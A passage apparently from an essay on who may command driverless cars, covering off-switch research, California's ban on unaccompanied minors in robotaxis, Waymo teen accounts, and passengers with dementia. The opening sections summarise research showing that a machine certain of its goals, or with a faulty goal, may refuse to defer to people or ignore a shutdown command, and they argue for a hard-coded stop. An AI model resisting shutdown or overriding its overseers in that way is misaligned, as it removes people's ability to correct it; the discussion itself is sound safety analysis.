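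Neth adds that a machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes can choose not to ask a person what she wants, because the answer might mislead it. Benavoli and colleagues found that if each message burdens the person, a machine with no uncertainty about her preferences never defers to her, even if she is perfectly rational. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 of a person's imperfect choices. The version that made a single best guess, with no measure of its uncertainty, never deferred either.

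### A button the software cannot refuse

These problems arise because the machine calculates whether obeying is worthwhile. A carmaker could remove the calculation and make the car respond to the button every time.

Carey favours hard-coding a machine to shut down when told to, because an error in its goals can also remove its reason to obey. In his example, a machine has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses the sign of part of its goal. The faulty machine has no reason to follow a shutdown command, and in 5% of cases it goes on to cause a loss of 50. The person can never gain more than 2, so the machine is not worth using. With hard-coded shutdown, the person can earn 0.9 on average. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check separately from the rest of the code.

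In a car, that module could guarantee that pressing the button makes the car begin to stop. It could not easily complete the stop, because steering to the kerb takes most of the software that might be faulty. Cutting the power would be simpler, but it could leave the passenger in a lane of moving traffic. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the machine's task. That may suit a program running on a desktop computer, but the value of stopping a car depends heavily on where the car is.

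A stop button that always works will also work when a toddler presses it. Carey's proposal protects people from a faulty machine, whereas the toddler example is about protecting a person from her own mistakes, and a single button cannot fully do both. If the button makes the car stop at the next safe place, it should usually work no matter who presses it, because a needless stop does less harm than failing to stop in an emergency.

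### When strangers bear the risk

The machine serves one person in both Berkeley papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) includes the off-switch game in a framework for several agents, but its version still has one human, who acts rationally with some probability.

A car on a public road puts other people at risk. Suppose the woman asks to stop on the freeway shoulder, and all the harm from stopping, set at 30, falls on the drivers behind her. A car designed to weigh only her interests would ignore that harm and obey her if she erred less than 24% of the time, while one designed to weigh everyone's would obey her only if she erred less than about 4% of the time.

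Even an entirely rational passenger can give an order that the car should refuse. Suppose driving faster is worth 2 to her, but the added danger is worth −5 to other people. Under Theorem 3, the best machine would still obey her, because reward in the theorem depends only on what she wants. Learning more about her preferences would not help. A considerate passenger would take the other drivers into account before asking, but some passengers may not be considerate, and regulators have good reason to set speed limits without consulting her.

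The advice to err towards obedience is therefore strongest for requests that usually make the ride safer for everyone, such as slowing down or stopping somewhere safe. It is much weaker when obeying would increase the danger to others. A child or a drunk adult who tries to take the wheel puts pedestrians at risk, so the car should refuse unless it has good evidence that the person can drive.

The owner in the snow is asking the car to slow down and to let her drive. The car can slow down for almost anyone who asks, including her child, without handing over the driving. Before it lets the owner drive, it has to assess how well she drives on ice.

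## Children who ride alone

A fourteen-year-old girl might take a robotaxi home from volleyball practice while her parents are at work. Passengers may not touch the controls, so she would not be driving. Her parents, the company and the state may still disagree about whether she can ride without an adult and how much of the trip she can direct herself.

### A school shuttle in Florida

An early federal intervention over children in a driverless vehicle concerned a 2018 pilot in which the pupils did not ride alone. The transport company Transdev used a driverless shuttle to take children to school at Babcock Ranch, a new community in southwest Florida. According to Transdev, at most five pupils rode on Fridays, travelling three blocks along private roads at up to 8 miles an hour. Their families had agreed to it, and a safety monitor was always on board.

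NHTSA told Transdev to stop carrying schoolchildren in the shuttle, a test vehicle that did not comply with federal safety standards. In March 2018 the agency had let Transdev import it temporarily for a specific demonstration. NHTSA said that Transdev had not disclosed it would carry schoolchildren, and that school buses must meet rigorous standards of their own because their passengers are vulnerable. It warned that Transdev could face a civil penalty or have to export the vehicle. Transdev replied that it had already ended the pilot a week early, out of deference to the agency.

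NHTSA's order to Transdev is a poor precedent for banning solo rides, because the agency objected to the vehicle and its undisclosed use, and no child was riding alone. But it does show that parental consent has limits, since the families' approval did not affect whether Transdev could lawfully carry their children.

### Twelve in North Carolina, eighteen in California

North Carolina had already set an age limit in 2017, in a law that took effect on December 1 of that year. The General Assembly's *Regulation of fully autonomous vehicles* bars a parent or legal guardian from knowingly letting a child under 12 occupy a fully autonomous vehicle that is moving or has its engine running, unless someone aged 18 or over is supervising. A twelve-year-old may therefore ride alone, as the law firm Poyner Spruill pointed out.

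Only a parent or guardian can break this rule, so a company that carries a nine-year-old alone does not violate it, and neither does a babysitter who puts him in the car. The wording also leaves some doubt about where the supervising adult must be. A father watching his son over a video link could argue that he is supervising him, but a court might well reject that argument because he could not help the boy out of the car after a crash.

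The same North Carolina statute makes the parent or guardian responsible for a breach of the child-restraint law in a fully autonomous vehicle, with no exception for a parent who isn't in the car. Even if the car won't set off until everyone has buckled up, a twelve-year-old could unbuckle halfway home, and his mother could be liable for something she could neither see nor prevent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act leaves unclear who is responsible for the seat belt when a child rides without a user-in-charge.

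California set a much higher minimum age. In November 2020 the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) created the permits that let companies charge for driverless rides. Its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) bars anyone under 18 from riding unaccompanied, whoever books the car. Waymo had asked the CPUC to change the draft. It read an earlier decision as requiring companies only to make sure that adults did the booking, which would have let a mother order a car for her daughter and stay at home. The commissioners refused, writing that Waymo's version would create a "loophole" through which an adult could charter a car for a minor without being in it.

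The commissioners dealt with the request in one paragraph, among the corrections and clarifications rather than the substantive changes. The paragraph explains how Waymo's wording would have defeated the ban, but not why the ban should cover a seventeen-year-old as well as a toddler. Protecting passengers was the first of the decision's four goals. It is easy to see how banning small children from riding alone serves that goal, but harder to see how it helps to ban a sixteen-year-old who has a new licence and can drive herself across San Francisco.

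In December 2024 the CPUC set conditions under which ride-hailing companies with human drivers could carry minors without their parents, including background checks, driver training and a way for parents to follow the trip live. Uber then closed its teen service in California, after the CPUC required fingerprints from every driver who carried unaccompanied minors, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Waymo begins offering teen accounts, starting in metro Phoenix*. A robotaxi removes the danger that a driver might harm a child, but it also has no adult in the car to carry out most of the conditions.

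### Parents who book anyway

Many parents in San Francisco and Silicon Valley ignore the ban. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* (2026), which first appeared in the San Francisco Chronicle, gives several examples. Laura Mancuso's fifteen-year-old daughter needed to cross the city on a Saturday evening in November, and driving her there and back would have taken about two hours. Her parents put the Waymo app on her phone, connected it to her father's account and paid $39.75 for the ride. Another mother uses Waymo for her children, aged fourteen and eleven. A third, who feared losing her account if named, has a fourteen-year-old daughter who, like her friends, takes a robotaxi about once a week.

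These parents want to free up their evenings, but many also consider a robotaxi safer than a ride-hailing driver or a friend who has just passed the driving test. Mancuso said that if she had been drinking and her daughter rang from the beach at ten at night, she would send a Waymo rather than tell her to take the bus.

Waymo can suspend the accounts of parents who break its age rule by letting their children ride alone. Its lawyer, Jack Stoddard, told a CPUC judge that the company knew of cases, some of them from press reports. Cabin cameras help Waymo spot breaches of its terms, including the age rule, but the magazine Mass Transit describes the process as inexact. The company says it tries to respect passengers' privacy, and to some extent it has to trust customers to follow the rules.

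Uber and Lyft had a similar problem a decade earlier and relied heavily on their drivers to handle it. *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), from the union SEIU, reproduces the plans in which they explained their methods to the CPUC in 2016. An Uber driver who thought a passenger looked too young could ask her age, cancel the trip and report it. Lyft told its drivers to ask for the passenger's name and check it against the one in the app. Uber opposed mandatory ID checks, saying they would be intrusive and could exclude people without ID. It cited a 2006 Brennan Center for Justice study, which found that as many as 11% of American citizens had no government-issued photo ID.

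In a robotaxi, software or a distant employee has to judge the passenger's age from a camera image. A six-year-old is easy to recognise, but a tall sixteen-year-old may look older than a slight woman of twenty. Any check strict enough to catch most teenagers will therefore also flag some adults, possibly more adults than minors. In a hypothetical service where 20 of every 1,000 rides carry a minor alone, and the checks flag 18 of those rides and 5% of the others, staff would question 18 minors and 49 adults. With more accurate checks that wrongly flagged only 1% of the other rides, they would question about 10 adults.

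The company then has to decide what to do with a girl it discovers in the middle of a trip. Uber's 2016 plan accepted that a driver who found a minor waiting late at night in a rough neighbourhood might reasonably take her home and report the trip afterwards, and Uber did not want to punish drivers for that. A robotaxi company should usually take the girl home too and deal with the account holder afterwards, because ending the ride at once would leave her on a street that neither she nor her parents had chosen.

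The ban may also make a teenager riding on her father's account hesitate to press the help button, because he could lose the account if she calls. If she does press it, the agent may assume that the passenger is an adult.

### The union's complaint

In March 2026 the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents Uber and Lyft drivers among many other workers, complained to the CPUC that Waymo was routinely carrying unaccompanied minors. The union asked for penalties for past rides and an order that Waymo obey the ban.

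At the first hearing, on June 30, the union's lawyer, Scott Kronland, described three injuries. He said drivers lost business to a competitor doing something most of them were not allowed to do. Union members who work on or near roads, such as school crossing guards, were at risk because a child might get out unexpectedly or fail to cope in an emergency. Members who were parents worried about their own children.

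The CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026) shows that the two judges were openly doubtful. Anthony Colbert asked whether lone minors were also at risk in cars with human drivers, and whether the complaint should cover those companies too. Kronland answered that such services often follow safety protocols, but the CPUC had approved none for driverless cars. Colbert also asked for an example of a complaint that had led the CPUC to fine a company, and Kronland could not think of one on the spot. He confirmed that the union had not gone to the CPUC's enforcement division, which usually handles penalties.

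The hearing did not resolve the union's allegations. Judge Leah Goldberg said at the outset that she would decide nothing that day and that Commissioner Christine Harada would determine the scope of the case later. Waymo was planning to file a motion to dismiss the case.

The union has a commercial interest in the outcome, but that does not make it wrong about the rule, which is quite clear. It is less clear how much a company must do to enforce it. If a father books a ride in his own name and his daughter rides alone, he has broken Waymo's terms. Whether Waymo has also broken the CPUC's rule may depend on what its cameras showed and what its staff did about it.

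In May, with the complaint pending, CPUC staff reviewing Waymo's updated safety plan asked the company how it kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars. Waymo replied two weeks later that it had age requirements for opening an account, ways to detect minors in the car and intervene, penalties for customers who broke its terms, and procedures for when it found a minor alone. Staff approved the plan on August 14.

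That approval is weaker evidence than it may appear. California Public Utilities Commission staff judged the answer "responsive", meaning that Waymo had supplied the information they wanted. Their letter does not report how many children the cameras detect or how often adults are questioned by mistake. It also concerns Waymo's plan for the future, while the union wants penalties for past rides.

### Will California lift the ban?

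The CPUC can change the rule itself. On August 28, 2025, it opened proceeding R.25-08-013 on driverless passenger services, which covers its policy on unaccompanied minors (CPUC, 2025). In a draft of the opening order, the CPUC acknowledged that companies might soon want to carry minors and asked whether it should let them.

The draft suggests that a permit might carry the conditions the CPUC set for human drivers in 2024, adapted for driverless cars. The CPUC asked whether companies should have support staff who handle only minors' rides, whether remote staff who speak to minors should pass background checks, and what a safety plan should say about pickups, drop-offs and crashes. It also asked how companies should report minors' rides so that it could track incidents.

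The San Francisco County Transportation Authority urged the CPUC to keep the ban on unaccompanied minors, given the "nascent state" of the industry. On September 4, 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a ruling on several other issues and left unaccompanied minors to a later one (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*). The commission could vote on the proposal as early as October 8, but adopting it would leave the ban in place until the commission took up the subject separately.

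### Waymo's teen accounts

Waymo has opened its cars to teenagers, but only outside California. It began in the Phoenix area in July 2025 with accounts for those aged 14 to 17, each linked to a parent's account. It added Nashville on September 22, 2026, and Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa on December 2, bringing the total to eight areas, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo launches driverless rides for teens in Houston*. By then the minimum age was 13.

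Waymo's minimum age for riding alone is a year higher than North Carolina's. Uber, whose teen service uses human drivers, is testing rides in three American cities for ten-year-olds, who are too young under either limit.

To set up an account, the parent sends an invitation from the Waymo app and the teenager accepts it. A parent can link up to five teenagers, must register a credit card, and receives the receipts. The teenager needs a Google account and an ordinary smartphone. Phones made for children, such as those from Gabb, do not run the app, so a teenager who has one will need a different phone to ride.

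In Phoenix in 2025, Waymo let parents follow a trip only if the teenager chose to share it, while Uber notified parents automatically. Waymo had surveyed customers about several subscription packages, including one with automatic sharing, but launched the service without any of them. By December 2026 it had moved closer to Uber's approach. According to Infobae, as soon as a teenager requests a car, Waymo now texts the parent a link for following the route in real time. Users can turn these notifications off. A fourteen-year-old who could do so would have almost as much privacy as the first riders in Phoenix, so it matters whether the parent or the teenager controls the setting.

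The arrangement in December 2026 divides authority roughly as follows.

| Matter | Parent | Teenager | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding without an adult | Invites the teenager to open a linked account | Accepts, then requests each ride | Sets the minimum age and the cities |
| Destination | No listed control | Chooses it | Keeps the trip inside the local service area |
| Companions | No listed control | May bring guests aged 13 or over | Allows four passengers at most |
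| Following the trip | Gets a link by text | Does not need to share it | Sends the link automatically |
| Problems on the way | May join a three-way call | Talks to support staff | Decides whether to call the parent or send another car |

The teenager can probably change the destination during the ride too. Waymo lets riders do this in the app, and the restrictions Infobae lists for teen accounts do not rule it out. The girl could therefore set off for home and go to a friend's house instead.

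### Can a parent choose where the car goes?

Neither Infobae nor FOX 26 Houston lists a way for parents to set the destination in advance or block a change to it. This is only weak evidence that no such control exists, but a company that wanted to reassure parents would have good reason to advertise one.

The parent has some indirect influence. The parent gets the link when the teenager requests the car, so a mother who objects can call her daughter before the car arrives. If the route changes later, she may notice and call again. But this works only if the mother is watching and her daughter answers and obeys.

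Some parents would also like to limit where a car can take their child. A thirteen-year-old might ride to meet someone who has befriended him online, and his mother may not realise until the car is nearly there. If she could limit his rides to home, school and the sports ground, she could prevent that trip without watching a map.

A fixed destination could also put a child in danger. Suppose a boy is on his way to his father's flat when his father rings, drunk and shouting. The boy needs to be able to go somewhere else, and the adult who would have to approve the change may be the one he is afraid of. A girl who finds nobody at home has a more ordinary reason to redirect the car.

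It would be better to let parents limit a trip's initial destination but allow the teenager to switch at any time to one of several places the family has agreed on, such as a grandmother's house. The car could notify the parent of the switch without waiting for permission. A parent who wanted to approve every change would find this too loose, but she can keep a younger teenager off the service altogether.

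A teenager with a Waymo account may bring a 13-year-old friend, and the rules, as Infobae reports them, do not require that the friend's parents consent or be told where the car is. A parent who decided against a Waymo account for their child might therefore never learn that the child had ridden in a Waymo car.

Staff decide when to involve a parent. Waymo said at the Phoenix launch that specially trained agents would do so if necessary, and they can now add the linked adult to the call with the teenager. They should always involve a parent after a crash or a breakdown. The choice is less obvious when a girl feels sick from drinking at a party. Her parents would want to know, but if she expects the agent to call them, she may not ask for help, or may not take the Waymo at all.

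### What an accompanying adult does

The strongest objections to children riding alone concern tasks other than driving. Safe Kids Worldwide, a child-safety organisation, has published recommendations from a consortium that wants lawmakers to decide explicitly whether children may travel alone in automated vehicles. If lawmakers allow some children to do so, the consortium wants conditions such as a minimum age and a way to monitor the car and communicate with the child.

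One of the adult's jobs is to fasten a young child into the right seat. A sensor can detect an open buckle, and an agent can ask a ten-year-old to close it, but neither can tighten the harness on a three-year-old. Safe Kids Worldwide notes that the law can indirectly decide whether children who need child seats may ride alone. If it makes an adult in the car responsible for the restraint, these children cannot ride alone. If it lets an adult buckle the child in and leave, it still has to establish who is responsible during the trip.

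Emergencies require more of the passenger. After a collision or a breakdown, a child may have to undo the belt, leave the car safely and wait for help. A child who falls ill has to recognise it and explain it to someone outside the car. Children left in parked vehicles can also die from the heat, and the consortium fears that this could happen more often if the law allowed children to be unattended in automated cars.

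An adult driver also hands the child over at the end of the trip. A parent who drives a seven-year-old to a piano lesson can see the teacher open the door. A robotaxi can stop at the correct address but cannot easily tell whether the person on the pavement is the teacher. The CPUC's interest in rules for pickups and drop-offs suggests that the commission takes this problem seriously.

In a level 3 car, an adult might have to take over the driving, so a child could ride alone only in a car at level 4 or above, such as a Waymo.

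A typical fourteen-year-old can do most of the other jobs herself, such as buckling her belt, phoning her parents and finding her front door. She is more likely to struggle in a serious emergency, especially if the agent on the line needs her to describe calmly where she is and who is hurt.

### Do parents want it?

Surveys taken before robotaxis became common found little enthusiasm for letting children ride alone. Safe Kids Worldwide cites a 2017 survey by Haboucha and colleagues in which 13% of parents were willing to have an empty automated vehicle collect their child from school. In a 2018 survey by Hand and Lee, 7% said they would definitely send a child without an adult in the car, while 52% were hesitant and undecided.

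Parents in a small experiment were slightly more accepting. *Self-Driving Vehicles and Child Passenger Safety*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a study in which 19 parents of children aged 8 to 16 drove a simulator and then rode in it while it drove itself. Afterwards, 63% said they would be comfortable using such a car alone or with their child, but only 21% (four parents) would let the child ride in one alone.

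When asked how they would prefer a child to travel, 11 of the 19 parents chose public transport, five an automated vehicle and two a taxi, and one rejected all three. These parents were therefore warier of a taxi with an unknown driver than of a car with no driver. Of the children surveyed, 57% said they would feel safest in the automated vehicle.

In focus groups, parents agreed that a child's maturity and judgement under stress mattered more than age. This supports asking each parent for permission, because parents know whether their child panics. A minimum age is still needed, since parents also have a strong interest in not having to drive, and they know much less than the company about how often its cars get stuck. Two parents wanted the car to take the child to a designated safe haven if it could not reach its destination. That would be considerably better than the side of the road,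 where a robotaxi with a problem may otherwise leave its passenger waiting.

Parents who have used robotaxis seem more willing to let their children ride alone, as Safe Kids Worldwide expected once the cars became familiar. But the people the Chronicle interviewed had already chosen to do this, so they may not be typical. Waymo said early in 2026 that hundreds of families in Phoenix, where this was legal, used teen accounts each week. These rides were probably a small part of its business.

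### Are they safe alone?

None of these surveys measures safety. The simulator could not injure anyone, and a parent's confidence in a car does not show how often it crashes. When the judges in the union's case asked what harm parents suffered, Kronland spoke of potential risks and did not mention an injured child. To compare the options properly, researchers would need the number of injuries per trip for minors riding alone and for minors driven by parents, friends or taxi drivers. No study described here provides either number.

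Waymo points to peer-reviewed research suggesting that its software avoids crashes better than human drivers do. If so, this should hold for teenage passengers too, because the car drives the same way whatever the passenger's age. But crash rates don't cover most of what worries the critics, such as a child who gets out into traffic or has an asthma attack in a stopped car.

The best argument for letting teenagers ride alone is that, for many families, it is at least as safe as the alternatives. The car follows the speed limit, a parent can watch the route and an agent is on call. California lets a teenager leaving volleyball practice take a bus, walk home or wait in the dark for an hour. Its ban on solo rides has also led teenagers to ride unsupervised on adult accounts, without the linked account and trained staff that Waymo provides in Phoenix.

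The best argument against letting children ride alone in driverless cars is that the whole service can fail at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. A human driver could have talked to a child passenger and worked out another way to get her home. Remote staff would have had to help many stranded passengers at once, and a frightened twelve-year-old would have had to wait in the same queue as the adults.

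One fourteen-year-old could not book a Waymo home from a shopping mall that day. Her mother was at an event without a car, and the girl spent an hour and a half on disrupted public transport. The mother called it a nightmare, but her daughter got home by herself, and the family kept using Waymo.

That episode is better evidence for letting teenagers ride alone than for banning them, because a fourteen-year-old coped when the service broke down. It is only one case, and she was not trapped inside a car. Before a company carries minors, the CPUC could reasonably require it to show how quickly it would reach every one of them in an outage. But if a company can show that, a ban on everyone under 18 is hard to justify. A six-year-old is different because he may not be able to undo his belt or say where he is, and a parent tracking the car on her phone may still be half an hour away.

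## A passenger with dementia

Without anyone having to examine the child first, a parent can refuse to let a six-year-old ride alone, but a daughter has no such power over an elderly mother with dementia, even if the mother is as likely as the child to get lost.

Suppose a woman with moderate dementia goes to a day centre on weekdays in a robotaxi that her daughter books. Halfway there one morning, she tells the car to take her to a house on Mill Lane that she moved out of twenty years ago. The car continues to the day centre, and she asks to get out.

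As of December 2026, there was no known published robotaxi policy on passengers with dementia, and no known trial of driverless rides with them. Disability advocates have worked with Waymo on helping passengers, including those with cognitive disabilities, according to WLRN's *Are Waymo's driverless cars the next step in accessibility?* (2026). AARP, an American organisation for older people, uses a buddy system to help older people get used to the service. A buddy could show the woman how to unlock the car, but someone still has to decide what the car does when she changes her mind.

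### An adult who may decide

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that an adult can make her own decisions. Anyone who thinks she cannot must establish that, and must first take all practicable steps to help her decide. An unwise choice does not by itself show that she lacks capacity.

To have capacity, the woman must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate her decision. A nod may be enough to communicate it, according to Dementia UK's *Capacity and decision-making*. The test applies to one decision at one time. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* state that a person can lack capacity in one matter and have it in another, and that capacity may fluctuate. The woman might be able to decide not to go to the day centre today but unable to plan a walk home.

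Her capacity may also change between the two rides of the day. Mersey Care, an NHS trust, says that a person with dementia may do better in the morning and gradually lose the ability to make decisions as the day goes on. A urinary infection can cause a separate spell of confusion. The company could not detect either change from a box in the app marked "dementia".

According to Dementia UK, anyone involved in the mother's care can assess her capacity, and a family member often does so for small everyday decisions. The daughter must reasonably believe that her mother cannot make the decision in question. Being her daughter does not give her standing authority over her mother's movements. If her mother signed a lasting power of attorney for welfare, the daughter can use it only for decisions that her mother can no longer make. An account modelled on those that link teenagers to their parents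 would therefore give the daughter more control than she is entitled to.

American law varies by state, but California's Probate Code takes a similar approach. It presumes that adults have capacity, and a diagnosis alone cannot rebut the presumption. A mental deficit counts only if it significantly impairs the person's ability to understand and appreciate the consequences of the type of decision at issue. Judges applying the code have time to hear evidence, but a support agent on a call with a confused passenger has only a minute or two.

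Before robotaxis existed, Robohub's *Kids with wheels* (2014) reported a reader poll on who should be allowed to ride alone in a driverless car. It found that 38% said yes for a child under driving age, 67% for a senior who no longer had a licence and 58% for a legally blind person. Another 5% to 10% in each case said yes with conditions. Readers chose to take part and the write-up gives no sample size, so the poll is of historical interest only. Its analysts suggested that readers trusted former drivers to cope in an emergency, but noted that some seniors have no licence because of cognitive decline. The question did not distinguish these seniors from those who stopped driving because of poor eyesight.

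### The house on Mill Lane

To decide whether to go to Mill Lane, the woman needs to know roughly where it is, who lives there now and how she will get back. If she says she knows the family sold the house and she would like to see the garden, she probably has capacity, even though she will miss lunch at the day centre. If she says her children are due home from school, and the children are in their fifties, she probably does not. The car receives the same address either way, so someone has to talk to her to find out whether she has capacity. The Act requires people to help her decide, so that person should remind her that she has moved and see whether she still wants to go.

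The company can decline the new address without settling whether the woman has capacity. Her daughter paid for a ride to the day centre, and a human taxi driver might also hesitate to go elsewhere at the daughter's expense. As long as the woman can still get out, refusing interferes much less with her freedom than keeping her in the car would. It still limits her, because if she cannot use the app or find another taxi, she can only continue to the day centre or get out onto the pavement.

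If she lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would do. The car might drive past Mill Lane before going on to the day centre. This would add a few miles and could give her most of what she wanted, but it could also upset her badly if the new owners have cut down her trees. Her daughter, unlike the company, can probably predict how she would react.

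### Asking to get out

When the woman asks to get out, she is making a different decision, which requires her to understand where she is, whether she can cross the road safely and how she will get to where she wants to go. She may manage this outside a café she knows but not beside a dual carriageway. She may also want to leave only because the car didn't do what she first asked, and then hearing a familiar voice could help her more than letting her out.

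The car should usually find a safe kerb and stop, because the theory of obedience favours honouring a request that does little harm. It is harder to say what should happen next. Under the 2005 Act, a carer may restrain someone who lacks capacity only if the carer reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the risk. Restricting the person's movement counts as restraint even if they don't resist, so keeping the car door closed or driving on could qualify.

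These provisions protect people who act in connection with a person's care. A daughter who takes her mother's arm at the kerb is clearly doing that, but a support agent who has watched the woman on a screen for thirty seconds may not be. The company would be wise to assume that the Act gives it little protection. It could much more easily justify a short delay while the agent finds out what is wrong than holding her until her daughter arrives from work. Other passengers also get locked in, and most of them have no impairment.

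### Helping her decide

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than the English Act. Under Article 12, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and states must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must "respect the rights, will and preferences of the person". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said that states should replace *substitute decision-making*, in which someone else decides for the person, with *supported decision-making*, in which someone helps the person to decide. If a serious effort fails to establish what the person wants, decisions should be based on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on what others think is good for them.

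Britain has ratified the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though several states have passed supported decision-making laws, starting with Texas in 2015. There, an adult with a disability can sign an agreement with a supporter, who may explain her options and help her communicate a choice but may not make it for her. The law is meant for people who have not lost capacity, so the woman would have needed to sign while her dementia was mild.

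In the robotaxi, supported decision-making would mostly be conversation. The daughter might use the car's speaker to tell her mother where she is, ask what she hopes to find at Mill Lane and offer to take her there on Saturday. If her mother mainly wants to be somewhere familiar, that may satisfy her.

Critics of the committee's view worry that it would leave her standing on a fast road because she asked to be there. The immediate danger is fairly easy to deal with, because a car should not let anybody out into moving traffic, whether or not they have dementia. Most people would pull a stranger back from a lorry he had not seen. But the woman could also get out at a quiet kerb and wander for hours in the cold, a danger most passengers do not face. The English Act is clearer here, since it allows brief and proportionate restraint of a person who cannot understand the risk. The convention's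 approach is still the better guide to what the agent should do first, which is to find out what she wants.

### What carers and people with dementia say

Researchers have asked both groups about automated cars in small studies, mostly using hypothetical questions. For *Can Automated Vehicles Be Useful to Persons Living With Dementia?*, Haghzare, Delfi and colleagues (2021) gave questionnaires to 20 current and former carers and interviewed them by video for 40 minutes to two hours. About two-thirds were sons or daughters of the person with dementia. The carers trusted automated cars less and thought they were less safe when they imagined that person using one than when they imagined using one themselves.

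Several of their fears apply to the ride to the day centre. They doubted that the person could agree a drop-off point or change the destination during the ride. One worried that a relative might enter the wrong address and not notice, and another that her mistake could land her "in any place in North America". A third asked what happens on arrival, since "You cannot just let the person [with dementia] out of a car."

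Another carer said that his relative needed the same route at the same time of day and would find even a switch to the highway confusing and distressing. If roadworks send a robotaxi down different streets on Tuesday, the woman could start asking for Mill Lane because she no longer recognises the way to the day centre. A setting that kept the car to one familiar route where possible might prevent the request.

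The carers also saw benefits. A driverless car could take the person to see friends, trips that families tend to drop when they only have time for medical appointments. It would also free everyone who shared the driving. But 90% of the carers had never used Tesla's Autopilot, the driver-assistance system the researchers asked about. All but one were recalling a period before the person stopped driving, in some cases ten years earlier.

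In a second study, *Automated Vehicles for People With Dementia*, Haghzare, Stasiulis and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine people with dementia, eight of whom then joined focus groups. The participants rated fully automated cars more highly than partly automated ones, and several spoke of regaining their freedom. Some would accept a fully automated car only if they could override it or switch it off, and participants called a car with no steering wheel dangerous. Yet most were not confident that they could take over the driving when prompted.

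This suggests that they needed a reliable way to object more than a steering wheel. A stop button answered by a person would provide one. One carer in the earlier study had the worse idea of giving his relative dummy controls to make him feel that he was driving. For the woman, that would be a cruel deception, because the car would go straight on when she turned the wheel towards Mill Lane.

The nine participants' own suggestions included stored medical details, a way to reach a carer in an emergency, and saved addresses that a passenger could call up with one word, such as "home". Saved addresses would usually help, but on this trip the woman might say "home" and mean Mill Lane, and the car would take her to the address her daughter had saved. She would be safe there, but the car would have overridden her choice without telling her. It should repeat the address aloud before it turns round.

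Only two of the nine described their dementia as moderate, and all but one still drove. The woman is likely to have more advanced dementia than most of them, and to be less aware of what she can no longer do.

Larger studies provide less evidence about the choice of destination. Park, Zahabi and colleagues (2024), in *Automated vehicles for older adults with cognitive impairment*, surveyed 435 older adults, with and without impairment, and 188 caregivers and other people who provide support. They found that people's views of automated cars were related to their level of impairment, mobility and knowledge of the technology, and they recommended education and simulator training. Such education and training could work for someone with mild impairment, but a carer in the 2021 study doubted that it would "actually sink in" as dementia progressed.

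*A Scoping Review on On-Road Risks Associated with Driving with Dementia* (Walker, Herron and colleagues, 2025) covered 40 studies, 17 of which reported that drivers got lost or had trouble with unfamiliar routes. A level 4 car can remove that risk only if somebody gives it the right address. The review also noted a lack of research on how people with dementia would use such technology.

A pilot in Detroit came closer to real rides, although it was not a dementia trial. *Evaluation of a Self-Driving Shuttle Service to Improve Mobility of Older Adults* (St. Louis, Zakrajsek and colleagues, 2025) reports that 298 people, all disabled or aged 62 and over, enrolled in the pilot's first three months. The shuttles ran between 128 pre-programmed stops, always with a safety operator on board. A passenger could have gone to Mill Lane only if it was near a stop, and she could have asked the operator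 for help.

### Four designs

A company could let the rider, the account holder or a person on call make the final decision, or it could follow a plan the rider agreed to earlier. In the woman's case, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Design | "Take me to Mill Lane" | "Let me out" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the rider | The car goes to the old house | The car stops and she leaves | She may end up alone and lost |
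| Obey the account holder | The car goes on unless the daughter agrees | The daughter decides | The daughter gets a power that the law does not give her |
| Call a human | An agent talks to her first | The car stops and the agent talks to her | The agent is a stranger and may be slow |
| Follow limits agreed in advance | The car checks the plan and calls someone she chose | The car stops and calls the same person | She may no longer want what she agreed to |

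Obeying the rider fits the presumption of capacity, and it is a reasonable default for a company that knows nothing about her. But it fails badly if she is confused. She is distressed and at a house that now belongs to strangers, and by the time they open the door, the car has left for its next passenger.

The company should let the daughter who holds the account give information and talk to her mother, but it should not give her a veto. She seems a natural choice to decide about the ride because she knows her mother and pays for it. But if her mother were having a clear morning and wanted to visit a solicitor about her will, the daughter could use a veto to stop her, and the company would have no idea that anything was wrong. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, an interview study with people with dementia and family carers, Löbe and Petersen warn that assistive technology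 can reinforce unequal power as well as increase independence.

Robotaxi companies already have remote staff check on passengers who fall asleep. The staff speak through the car's speakers, look through its cameras and, if they get no response, often have to call 911, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. An emergency medical commander said only about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital.

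The same routine could go wrong for a passenger with dementia. The woman may not understand where the voice is coming from, and may not answer it. If the agent then follows the script for an unresponsive passenger, the next thing she sees will be firefighters opening the door. The agent should call her daughter first unless there are signs of injury or illness.

### Limits she agrees to herself

For *Assistive Technology System for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2024), Kondyli, Davidson and colleagues built a prototype of the fourth design for people with *mild cognitive impairment*, a stage between normal ageing and dementia. They first interviewed seven experts, 11 older adults without the impairment, seven with it or with mild to moderate dementia, and the carers of those seven. They then held four design sessions.

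In their system, the rider and her carer use a phone app to choose in advance what the car should do in an emergency. If the car detects a possible health problem, it proposes one action at a time, such as calling a contact or going to a hospital, and the rider can accept or refuse each one. If she does not answer, the car treats silence as permission and moves on to a default. It waits 20 seconds for an answer when it proposes the hospital.

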